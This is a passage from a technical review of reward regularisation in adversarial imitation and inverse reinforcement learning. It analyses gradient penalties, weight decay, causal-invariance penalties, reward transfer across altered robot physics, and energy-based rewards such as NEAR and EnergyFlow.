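The discriminator's learning rate partly explains how agents managed without a regulariser. The best rate was $10^{-6}$ for agents trained with an entropy bonus, with PUGAIL or with no regulariser, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. With the other regularisers, the rate mattered little. The entropy bonus and PUGAIL change only the loss, not the inside of the network, so Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning acts as a regulariser when nothing inside the network does. An explicit regulariser may therefore be useful mainly because the designer doesn't have to find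 that rate.

### Human demonstrations

Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and lower discriminator learning rates, which suggests that a discriminator overfits more easily to the quirks of human behaviour. PUGAIL beat spectral normalisation on the two human datasets, and on the human hammer data a gradient penalty with a target slope of 0 did much better than one with a target slope of 1.

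Part of the difference comes from how the data were collected. The human operators stopped when they judged the task complete, but every episode for the imitating agents lasted 200 steps, so an agent might be unable to match the human data however well it learned. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only two environments, and they caution against general conclusions.

The scores are also harder to interpret here. The human hammer demonstrations averaged 3,071, and the best agent trained on them finished at about 18,300, roughly six times as high, so it did not copy them closely. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the demonstrations failed. They also point out that the door environment gives the most reward when the door is fully open, while a human may stop just short of that, in which case the simulator's reward is not quite the true reward.

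### Do dropout and weight decay limit steepness too?

Orsini and colleagues challenge the necessity claim because they got excellent results without an explicit regulariser. They used the same robots but skipped an easy pendulum task. In a revised version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout, weight decay and mixup also encourage a Lipschitz reward, though less directly, which would mean the two studies agree.

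The argument is strongest for weight decay. AdamW, the optimiser in Orsini and colleagues' experiments, changes a weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$ per update, and weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ shrinks it by $\eta\lambda|w|$. The two balance at $|w| = 1/\lambda$, so a coefficient of 10 holds every weight to about 0.1. The best discriminator for HalfCheetah had 23 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output. The norms of its two weight matrices are at most $0.1\sqrt{23 \times 64} \approx 3.8$ and $0.1\sqrt{64} = 0.8$, and their product limits the slope of the raw output $z$ to about 3, compared with 1 under spectral normalisation.

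Blondé and colleagues cite a result that a dropout rate of $r$ multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by $1-r$. This holds for fixed weights, but training can cancel this reduction by making the weights larger. Mixup trains $D$ to change gradually. Between an expert point at 1 and a learner's point at 0, the best $D$ under uniform blending is $D(x) = x$. The slope of $z$ is then $1/(x(1-x))$, which is 4 in the middle and grows without limit towards either end, so mixup smooths $D$ much more than it smooths a reward equal to $z$.

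The reply does not address the runs with no regulariser. A low learning rate might explain them, although it only delays steepness. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) derives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of updates. After a million updates at $10^{-6}$, each weight in the HalfCheetah discriminator could have reached about 1, and the same calculation as before then allows a slope of around 300. The real slope may be far lower, but nobody has reported it.

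### A test of the reply

The reply can still be tested if someone first sets a limit on the reward's Lipschitz constant, which measures its steepest slope. Every network of this kind with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant, so requiring the reward to be Lipschitz excludes none of them unless the requirement specifies a limit. Without one, any regulariser that works could count as an indirect limit on slope.

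Khromov and Singh bound the Lipschitz constant from below by the largest gradient at sampled data points and from above by the product of the layers' norms. In a small classification problem, the bounds were 136 and 389, and dense sampling of the whole input space gave 144, much closer to the lower bound. For a large image classifier, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, though the gap should be far smaller for a discriminator with one hidden layer.

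The upper bound also shows why the size of the weights is a poor substitute for measuring the slope. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) notes that the Lipschitz constant depends on the product of the layers' norms, not their sum. If two single-weight layers both have a weight of 2, the squared weights sum to 8 and the slope is 4. If the weights are 3 and 0.1, the squared weights have a larger sum, 9.01, but the slope is only 0.3.

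A suitable experiment would go as follows:

1. Train agents with each of the seven regularisers and with none, at several strengths and discriminator learning rates.
2. Throughout training, measure the gradient of the reward (not of $D$) at expert data, at replayed data and on lines between them.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the reward over the same points, because otherwise halving the whole reward would count as smoothing.
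4. Compare the result with the agents' returns.

If the necessity claim is right, all the successful runs should have gentle slopes, including those with no regulariser and a low learning rate. Successful runs as steep as the failed ones would refute it. If slope also explains the whole benefit, dropout, weight decay and a gradient penalty should give equal returns when tuned to the same slope. Blondé and colleagues compared slope with return only across gradient penalties of different kinds and strengths, so their data can't settle this.

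The experiment should also include a regulariser that does not penalise slope. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a penalty on the square of the reward. A reward that flips between 0.5 and −0.5 at neighbouring states incurs the same penalty as a constant reward of 0.5. They prove that, when this is combined with a penalty on the policy, halving the error in their regularised objective takes about twice as much data. Earlier guarantees of similar generality, which concern ordinary imitation error, require four times as much. So regularisation can help, at least in theory, without making the reward smooth.

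With 30 seeds, ten tasks and these nine conditions, the test needs 2,700 agents for each choice of strength and learning rate, about half a percent of the number trained in the original study.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The ranking has not held up everywhere. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared five of the options on three miniature Atari games, using hyperparameters from Orsini and colleagues. They tested GAIL and a variant called DAIL, whose formula for turning $z$ into a reward came out of an automated search. A score of 1 again means expert level:

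| | None | Weight decay | Entropy bonus | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, Asterix | 1.18 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| GAIL, Breakout | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| GAIL, Space Invaders | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| GAIL, average | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| DAIL, average | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

GAIL scored highest on average without a regulariser and lowest with spectral normalisation. Asterix accounts for much of this. On the other two games, GAIL averaged 0.83 with the gradient penalty and 0.69 without a regulariser. The policies were also trained with PPO, which is nearly on-policy, and Blondé and colleagues had already found that on-policy training doesn't need the penalty. Since Chirra and colleagues reused settings tuned for other tasks, their table doesn't show how well each regulariser could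 do on these games.

Changing only the reward formula raised spectral normalisation's score from 0.32 to 0.80. This may be because spectral normalisation keeps $z$ in a narrow range. As $z$ rises from −1 to 0, GAIL's reward rises from 0.31 to 0.69 and DAIL's from 0.03 to 0.25. GAIL therefore gives poor play nearly half the reward it gives better play, and an agent can collect that reward just by staying alive.

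Other recent results are narrower. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports unstable training and worse performance without a gradient penalty, which fits the earlier finding that harder tasks need more regularisation. The method in *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses spectral normalisation in every layer and needs no gradient penalty, although all the competing off-policy adversarial methods did. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), spectral normalisation appeared to help in simulation and weight regularisation appeared to help on a real robot, but the researchers did not test either effect rigorously.

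In traffic simulation, *DecompGAIL* (2025) reports that gradient penalties modestly improved an older method but made a better one less realistic overall. The paper attributes this to the penalties blurring the sharp boundaries on which collisions and leaving the road depend. None of these papers repeats the wide random search, so the ranking Orsini and colleagues found remains a result about their ten tasks.

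### No retraining on a frozen reward

Orsini and colleagues scored only the policies that trained alongside each discriminator. They did not freeze a learned reward and train a new policy on it, or measure how far the learned reward was from the true one.

Their best configuration also leaves out both parts that AIRL adds to make its reward reusable. Building $\log \pi$ into the discriminator hurt performance significantly, mainly because it worked badly with one of the off-policy algorithms. The shaping term made little difference.

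A frozen discriminator from these experiments might still be of some use, because it learned to distinguish the expert from a replay buffer of old attempts. Suppose the learner now matches the expert, but half the buffer consists of earlier failures in other states. The ideal $z$ is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at the expert's states and very low at the failures, so a new policy could learn to avoid them. But how low $z$ is at a failure depends on how often earlier learners ended up there, not on how much the expert wanted to avoid it.

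If weight decay does limit how steep the reward can be, it can also shrink reward differences that the goal depends on. With a slope of at most 3, the reward can drop by only 0.3 across the ledge in the corridor. The shortcut beyond the ledge is worth 0.5, so an agent trained on that reward would cross the ledge to take it.

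## Simulated robots with altered physics: reusing a smoothed reward

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) tested whether new agents could learn from a finished reward, which Orsini and colleagues' study did not test. They used the same five robots, froze each learned reward, altered the simulator's physics and trained a new policy from scratch. With AIRL, a Lipschitz penalty turned failing rewards into usable ones for Walker2d and Hopper and improved the reward for HalfCheetah. It made the Humanoid's reward worse, and the Ant's results are too noisy to show whether it helped.

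### Ten noisy demonstrations and four physical changes

Ovinnikov and colleagues used pretrained policies as experts and recorded ten trajectories per robot. To make the demonstrations more varied, they added Gaussian noise to the expert's action with probability 0.3 at every step. They then learned a reward in three ways: with no regulariser, with the gradient penalty from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* applied to the discriminator, and with a causal-invariance penalty, which discourages patterns that fit some demonstrators better than others.

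For retraining they used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, and stopped after a million steps. Each new policy trained in a simulator where they had randomly perturbed one of four properties: the mass of the body, the range of the joints, the control range of the motors or the friction of the ground. They scored it with the true reward and used five random seeds. With AIRL rewards and altered joint ranges, the returns were:

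| Robot | No regulariser | Lipschitz penalty | Causal-invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | −3.5 ± 1.7 | 3202 ± 186 | 3670 ± 599 | 3565 ± 527 |
| Hopper | 49 ± 76 | 2544 ± 446 | 2907 ± 490 | 3120 ± 524 |
| HalfCheetah | 2311 ± 119 | 4294 ± 666 | 4654 ± 762 | 4341 ± 2020 |
| Humanoid | 3261 ± 2273 | 711 ± 356 | 4022 ± 671 | 4774 ± 2064 |
| Ant | −19 ± 255 | −214 ± 739 | 156 ± 875 | 3168 ± 1716 |

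The reported expert scores are the same for all four changes, so they probably come from the original simulator and are only a rough target.

The other three changes gave nearly the same pattern. This is how much the Lipschitz penalty added to the mean AIRL return:

| Robot | Body mass | Joint range | Motor range | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | +3392 | +3206 | +2780 | +3433 |
| Hopper | +3305 | +2495 | +2747 | +3162 |
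| HalfCheetah | +2343 | +1983 | +1639 | +2518 |
| Humanoid | −2663 | −2550 | −45 | −3075 |
| Ant | +613 | −195 | −470 | −319 |

If the spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, the Humanoid's losses are about 2.5 standard errors for body mass and joint range, and nearly six for friction. With altered motors, both rewards were almost useless (357 and 312), so the difference between them is uninformative. All four differences on the Ant are smaller than one standard error. Ovinnikov and colleagues appear to have reused the same learned rewards for every change in physics, so one poor set of Humanoid rewards could account for all the losses.

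Which robots the penalty hurts also depends on the method that learned the reward. With GAIL, the penalty lowered the Humanoid's return under every change and raised the returns of the other four robots. With MEIRL, a version of maximum-entropy IRL for large state spaces, it lowered the returns of the Ant and HalfCheetah every time and raised the Humanoid's average return from about 56 to about 1,000. The spread around that average was about 1,900, which would fit one run at about 4,800 and four near 57, so the penalty probably helped only one of the five Humanoid rewards. These results count against the simple explanation that the Humanoid's true reward is too steep for a Lipschitz penalty.

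On HalfCheetah, smoothed GAIL rewards led to returns of 4,168 with altered joints and 4,796 with altered friction, close to the expert's 4,341. These results are better than theory would suggest. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the visit frequencies GAIL compares depend on the training dynamics, so its reward should fail in a new environment. The changes to HalfCheetah's physics may have been too mild to expose this problem.

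The causal-invariance penalty gave the highest AIRL return in 18 of the 20 combinations of robot and change. Part of this lead may come from tuning. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose coefficients separately for each robot, from four nonzero values for causal invariance but only two for the Lipschitz penalty, and the best of four noisy results tends to be higher than the best of two. They also ran combinations of the two penalties, so some of the causal-invariance results may include smoothing. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap on the Humanoid, where the returns were 4,022 and 711, a difference of nearly ten standard errors.

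### A better reward, or one that is easier to learn from

The unregularised AIRL reward for Walker2d led to returns between −4 and 0 under every physical change, which suggests that it would have failed in the original simulator too. The tables do not include results for unaltered physics, which would have settled this.

SAC may be part of the reason. Its critic learns by bootstrapping, like the critic in Blondé and colleagues' system, which learned almost nothing from unpenalised rewards. Once the reward is frozen, its spikes stop moving, but they can still mislead the critic. So the penalty may have made the Walker2d and Hopper rewards easier for SAC to learn from without making them rank behaviour more accurately.

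In *BC-IRL*, the AIRL reward overfitted to the demonstrated routes. Its peak was still in the right place, because all the routes met at the goal, but the reward did badly in the retraining test. New policies starting from unfamiliar places ended on average 0.53 from the goal after 5 million steps, and 0.08 after 15 million. The agents had needed more time because nothing guided them towards the high reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues stopped at one million steps. Longer runs, or retraining with an on-policy algorithm, would show how much of the benefit of smoothing comes from helping agents find the high reward sooner.

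The same paper shows that a reward that works well under familiar conditions can do much worse under new ones. A robot arm had to reach goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and policies retrained there on AIRL's reward succeeded 96% of the time. When the goals came from a cube with 0.55-metre sides, the success rate fell to 34%, compared with 76% for the paper's own method. This test changed the goals but not the physics. The paper also lists no gradient penalty among its AIRL settings, so the result does not show whether smoothing would have helped.

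The Humanoid's return fell, which easier learning cannot explain. The unregularised AIRL reward contained enough information to train a fairly good policy under three of the four changes, but the penalised reward did not. Blondé and colleagues' Humanoid performed nearly as well as its expert with a gradient penalty, but its policy was trained alongside the reward. The causal-invariance penalty also affected imitation and reuse differently. It made no significant difference to the policies trained alongside the rewards, but a large difference after transfer. Ovinnikov and colleagues did not measure how far any of the robots' rewards were from the true ones.

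### A gradient norm that does not measure steepness

The causal-invariance penalty is also a squared gradient norm, but the gradient is not taken with respect to the inputs. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to get image classifiers to ignore accidental clues. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one photo collection stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. A classifier trained on the pooled photos may learn to recognise grass. But the link between cows and grass varies between the collections, while the shape of a cow does not, so Arjovsky and colleagues look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every collection.

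To test this, they multiply the classifier's output $\varphi$ by a dummy weight $w$ that always equals 1. For each collection $e$, they ask whether a slightly different $w$ would lower the loss $\mathcal{L}_e$:

$$\lambda \sum_e \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_e(w\varphi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when scaling the output up or down would not improve the results on any collection. Ovinnikov and colleagues apply it to the discriminator, using groups of expert demonstrators instead of collections of photographs. They assume that all the experts pursue the same task but have different personal preferences.

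The penalty discourages the discriminator from using a feature whose best weight differs between groups. Suppose $x$ is $+1$ on an upper path and $-1$ on a lower one, and the discriminator's raw output is $cx$. The learner takes each path half the time, while group A takes the upper path 90% of the time and group B 60%. The best $c$ would be 0.85 for group A alone and 0.20 for group B alone, and pooling the groups equally gives 0.51. At $c = 0.51$, the derivative with respect to $w$ is −0.077 for group A and +0.077 for group B. These cancel in the pooled loss, but the penalty adds their squares, which pushes $c$ towards zero. If both groups took the upper path 90% of the time, $c = 0.85$ would suit both, and the penalty would be zero.

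This calculation does not depend on the distance between the paths. With $c = 0.85$, the output changes by 1.7 from one path to the other. If the paths are 0.1 apart, the slope is 17, which a gradient penalty would suppress and the causal-invariance penalty allows. The causal-invariance penalty does suppress a gentle slope that reflects the taste of one group, which a gradient penalty would allow.

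The penalty may not reliably find what the groups share. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, in a linear model of classification, it works only if there are more groups than dimensions of accidental clues. Otherwise, the classifier relies on those clues. For the nonlinear case, the paper constructs a classifier that looks nearly perfect on the training groups but fails on groups that are different enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) adds that the version with a dummy weight can miss simple invariances and is extremely sensitive to sampling.

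The robot experiments are far from meeting the conditions in these proofs. Ten trajectories can form at most ten groups, while the Humanoid has 376 state coordinates. The trajectories also differ because of random noise in the actions rather than distinct preferences, so there are few systematic differences for the penalty to act on. Some of its benefit in these experiments may come from an ordinary reduction in overfitting.

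### What smoothing lost in a gridworld

The gridworld experiments are closer to the idea behind the penalty, because their demonstrators actually prefer different routes. In one of them, five groups of experts cross a grid from left to right, with 50 trajectories per group. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned a reward for each cell with maximum-entropy IRL and a small neural network. On a grid they can compute the model's predictions exactly, so the causal-invariance penalty reduces to the squared difference between the average features along one group's trajectories and the average features the model predicts.

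Without regularisation, the learned reward followed the particular trajectories in the data. Ovinnikov and colleagues smoothed it by penalising the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices. The resulting reward was tidier but no longer increased from left to right, even though moving right was the one thing all the experts had in common. With the causal-invariance penalty, the reward rose from left to right at both penalty strengths they tried.

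They judged these rewards by eye and show only one smoothed version, so a weaker penalty might have kept the trend. The trend is also gentle, so a penalty on gradients should have preserved it. Suppose the reward rises by 1 over ten cells, and one group's favourite row stands 1 above the rows beside it. The slope is 0.1 per cell along the trend and 1 at the edge of the row, so a zero-centred penalty on the squared gradient is 100 times as large at the edge. The penalty on spectral norms instead limits the weights of the whole network, so it may have shrunk the trend along with everything else.

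A gradient penalty would do well in that example only because the quirk is sharp and the goal is gradual. Suppose instead that every expert steps around one muddy cell, while one group drifts slowly towards the upper wall out of habit. The penalty would then flatten the low reward at the muddy cell, which reflects the goal, and keep the gradual reward for approaching the wall, which reflects only the habit. It smooths out sharp features of the reward whether they come from quirks or goals.

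Comparing groups gives better evidence, but it can still mislead, because a habit that all the groups share looks like a goal, and a real goal can look like a quirk if only one group's route passes near the mud. Group size also matters. In a second gridworld, with a sparse true reward in one corner, the experts took three different routes, with 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text (400, 25 and 3 in the figure caption). The unregularised reward and one with a penalty on the size of the weights both overfitted to these data. The reward learned with the causal-invariance penalty reflected all three routes, despite having very few examples of the rarest.

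### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Another approach is to change the environment before learning the reward. In the example of the bricked-up door, an expert recorded after the change would not keep pushing against the wall, so the demonstration would contradict the learner's stored reward for moving right.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition under which two such experts are enough. One expert's action probabilities leave one free number per state, as in the corridor. Two experts with the same reward and different dynamics leave two numbers per state, but both sets must produce the same reward for every state and action. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, this requirement is a system of linear equations in $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns. The experts determine the reward up to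 a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts there are. If the state includes the weather, and the weather changes independently of everything else, no demonstrations can show how much the experts like sunshine. This does no harm when someone trains a new policy, because every policy gets the same amount of sunshine.

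The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's action probabilities exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where relying on the condition can be badly misleading if the learner has only samples. There are two states, with a true reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in the first environment and a tiny effect in one state of the second. The rank condition holds however small this effect is, but both experts act almost at random, so the true reward with its sign flipped fits the demonstrations nearly as well.

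In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state. With their discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, we calculate that an agent trained on the flipped reward leaves that state on 64% of its visits, compared with 34% for an agent trained on the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are. They also give conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to slightly different dynamics. The robots that transferred well may be such a case.

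Since demonstrations are expensive, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose where to observe the expert. It first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests a demonstration where the response would be largest. The paper tested the resulting rewards in 1,000 unseen environments, after 100 demonstrations from a set of ten. The table gives the loss of return in the worst of the 1,000, multiplied by 100:

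| Source of the demonstrations | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase of taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, IRL | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| One environment, copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

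Observing the expert in several environments mattered more than actively choosing which ones, at least when the environments were evenly diverse. With a single environment, a reward learned by IRL transferred worse than a direct copy of the expert's actions. Active choice helped more when the set contained many near-duplicates and a few unusual environments. In a set of 100 random mazes, the learner did as well with 20 actively chosen demonstrations as with 100 collected by going through the mazes in turn.

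If an aspect of the reward affects behaviour only in environments outside the available set, more demonstrations from that set cannot reveal it, and the paper's guarantee includes a fixed error for this. The method also assumes a finite number of states and a reward linear in known features, and it needs a separate optimal policy for every environment, so it does not yet apply to robots like the Humanoid.

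AIRL extends to several environments more easily. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains one state-only reward $g$ for all of them and a separate shaping term $h_i$ for each. Each $h_i$ can be as steep as its environment requires, while $g$ has to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. This addresses the shaping error directly, whereas a smoothness penalty on $g$ removes the error only if it is steep.

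If the reward is frozen before retraining, any error in it carries over to the new policy. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead solve the equations for the original and new environments together. They prove that this removes the largest part of the effect of errors made in the original environment, and their experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with the theory. Their method requires knowing the new environment in advance, so it does not produce a single reward that can be used in any environment.

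New dynamics are a demanding test of a learned reward only if they take the agent into situations missing from the demonstrations. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the effect of such situations in RecSim, a simulator of recommendation systems, by hiding more and more of each task's preferred genre. For two existing methods, the return fell by 17 to 18 percentage points for every tenth of the agent's time spent in situations missing from that task's demonstrations. The return of the paper's own method, which learns many tasks' rewards jointly from shared components, did not fall detectably. The paper left a four-room gridworld and a driving simulator out of this test, partly because ordinary demonstrations there already covered everything relevant to the reward. The same may be true of a HalfCheetah with slightly altered joints.

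## Energy-based rewards and penalties on change over time

Three recent methods learn the reward before reinforcement learning starts, instead of using a discriminator, whose reward keeps changing during training. NEAR and EnergyFlow add noise to demonstrations and learn to remove it, while SPLASH penalises changes in the reward over time.

### Turning noise into an energy function

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, start from short pieces of expert movement, each consisting of a state and the state that follows it. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a piece $x$, which gives $\tilde x$, and train a network $e$ whose gradient should point from the noisy piece back to the clean one:

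$$\min_e \; \mathbb{E}\left[\Big\|\nabla_{\tilde x}\, e(\tilde x, \sigma) - \frac{x - \tilde x}{\sigma^2}\Big\|^2\right].$$

This is denoising score matching. Several clean pieces could have produced the same noisy one, so the best the network can do is to point towards their average. That direction is exactly the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, so $e$ learns the log-density up to a constant. This is the energy function, and it becomes the reward. (By the usual convention typical data have low energy, but Diwan and colleagues flip the sign so that a policy can maximise it.)

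The result is not Lipschitz continuous. If all the demonstrations sit at zero on a line, $e = -\tilde x^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This function is continuous and flat only at zero, so everywhere else its gradient points toward the demonstrations. But its slope grows without limit as the agent moves away. At distance 1, the slope's magnitude is 1 for $\sigma = 1$ and 100 for $\sigma = 0.1$.

The noise level $\sigma$ also determines how deep a ledge appears. Suppose the demonstrations cover the safe side evenly, right up to the edge, and the far side starts 0.1 beyond it. We calculate that the exact energy drops across the gap by 0.08 for $\sigma = 1$, by 1.1 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and by 53 for $\sigma = 0.01$. The drop doesn't depend on how much the expert dislikes the far side, so a harmless lawn that the expert never happened to cross would get the same one.

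### When typical behaviour is also rewarding

An energy function measures how typical behaviour is of the demonstrations. For state-action pairs, the log-density splits into two terms:

$$\log \rho_E(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log \rho_E(s),$$

where $\rho_E$ gives the expert's visit frequencies. If the expert fits the maximum-entropy model with a temperature of 1, the first term is the soft advantage, which is a shaped version of the true reward. The second term pays the agent for being where the expert often was, and in general it is not shaping. The energy is therefore guaranteed to be equivalent to the true reward only if the expert also visits all states equally often.

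*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes maximum-entropy IRL as also fitting an energy function, but over whole trajectories, with energy equal to the negative return. That model assumes this relationship between energy and reward. NEAR defines energy over single transitions, so it makes no such assumption.

The difference can change what an agent does. Suppose an expert spends 60% of the time in room A and 40% in room B. The log-densities are −0.51 and −0.92, so an agent that only maximises energy stays in room A. Liu, He and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with EBIL, an earlier method of this kind, in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*. In a two-dimensional navigation task, their agent tended to move back and forth near the start until they added a bonus for moving along. Diwan and colleagues report that NEAR's policies also tend to get stuck when the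 demonstrations contain the same movements in both directions.

Liu and colleagues also plotted learned rewards for an agent moving along a line. The energy their method learned matched the density of the expert's behaviour, while AIRL's reward looked inverted but still trained a good policy. They had programmed the expert's actions directly, so there was no true reward to compare the plots with.

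Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that smoothness helps training. A fully trained energy network gave little guidance away from the demonstrations, and on some tasks agents learned better from a half-trained one, which modeled the expert less accurately but gave a smoother reward. But with near-optimal demonstrations on Hopper, their method, EBIL, scored 2,402, compared with 3,118 for GAIL and 3,399 for AIRL. They attribute the lead of these two adversarial methods partly to gradient penalties.

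### Lowering the noise in stages

NEAR uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. The policy first trains on the energy for the highest level, which should give useful guidance even to an untrained policy. When the average energy of its movements has risen by a set percentage since the last switch, training moves to the next lower level. If the average falls by the same percentage, training goes back a level.

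Diwan and colleagues train a single network $e(x)$ and divide it by $\sigma$, a shortcut from image generation. All 50 rewards therefore have the same shape, and each is about 1.17 times as large as the one before. In principle, each switch would instead replace a blurred picture of the demonstrations with a sharper one.

Rescaling still has an effect because the policy trains on $\tanh((r - \bar r)/10)$, where $r$ is the energy and $\bar r$ is its recent average, rather than on the energy itself. A movement whose energy is 1 above average at $\sigma = 20$ receives a reward of 0.10. At $\sigma = 2$, the same movement is 10 above average and receives 0.76. The later stages therefore make small improvements count for more, but they add no new detail about the demonstrations. The reward also changes slightly as the moving average changes.

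When Diwan and colleagues held the noise at about 9.2 instead of lowering it in stages, the results for walking and running hardly changed. For a crane pose, the error was 1.38 with fixed noise and 0.94 with staged lowering, but the runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

### NEAR against adversarial motion priors

The main comparison is with adversarial motion priors, the character-animation system from *AMP*, which kept its gradient penalty in these runs. The experiment therefore compares an energy function with a smoothed discriminator, not with an unregularised one. A simulated humanoid learned each skill in five separate runs. The table gives the average pose error in metres:

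| Skill | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR did worse on four of the six skills, most clearly on the spin kick, where the gap is about four standard errors. Diwan and colleagues attribute its weakness on single clips to the difficulty of estimating a density from so little data, whereas a discriminator only has to tell two kinds of movement apart. In four of the six skills, NEAR came closer to the expert on a measure of how smoothly the body moves, but smooth motion does not show that the reward is smooth.

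Each learned reward was also combined with a hand-written reward for reaching a target. NEAR earned more of the hand-written reward than AMP when the humanoid had to run to the target (1.74 against −0.15). The difference for walking was within the spread, and AMP did slightly better when the task included a punch.

None of these experiments compares the energy with a true reward. The demonstrators were people in motion-capture suits, and their true rewards are unknown. Diwan and colleagues plot both learned rewards in an L-shaped maze, where NEAR's is smoother and stays the same throughout training. The maze has no true reward either. AMP is still in use. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on it and mentions gradient penalties as one optional way to stabilise it.

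### Rewards inside diffusion policies

Many robots now choose actions with a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and removes noise from it step by step. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, extract a reward from this process with a method called EnergyFlow. They assume a maximum-entropy expert with soft action values $Q$ and temperature $\alpha$. Differentiating the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities with respect to the action gives

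$$\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The left side is the direction in which an ideal denoiser moves a slightly noisy action, so the expert's action values rise in that direction.

We can find how much better one action is than another by adding up the denoiser's arrows along a path between them, but only if every path gives the same answer. Suppose actions have two coordinates and the arrow at $(x,y)$ is $(-y,x)$, so the arrows circle the origin. Moving in a straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ gains 1, as does each further step to $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and back to $(1,0)$. Each action is better than the last, yet the path returns to its start with a total gain of 4, so no reward can express this preference.

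An ordinary diffusion policy outputs the arrows directly, so nothing prevents such cycles. EnergyFlow outputs one number, the energy $E(s,a)$, and uses $-\nabla_a E$ as the denoising direction. Because this is a gradient, its total is the same along every path between the same two actions. Ji and colleagues argue that this restriction also helps the policy generalise, because their bound on its complexity does not contain the factor $\sqrt{d}$ that appears for unrestricted arrows in $d$ dimensions. But the bound does contain the Frobenius norm of a derivative matrix, which can itself grow as $\sqrt{d}$, even for features that copy their input.

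The theory also includes an error bound. If the learned arrows are wrong by at most $\eta$ at every action, the energy difference between actions $a$ and $a'$ in the same state is wrong by at most

$$\eta\,\|a - a'\|.$$

With $\eta = 0.2$ and two actions 3 apart, the error is at most 0.6, so the ranking is correct if the true difference exceeds 0.6. The bound holds only if the arrows are accurate even at actions the expert never takes. Ji and colleagues call this a mild assumption because neural networks with bounded weights are Lipschitz. But the Lipschitz condition only prevents the arrows from changing abruptly, and a network whose arrows are all zero satisfies it while being wrong everywhere.

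### Comparing one state with another

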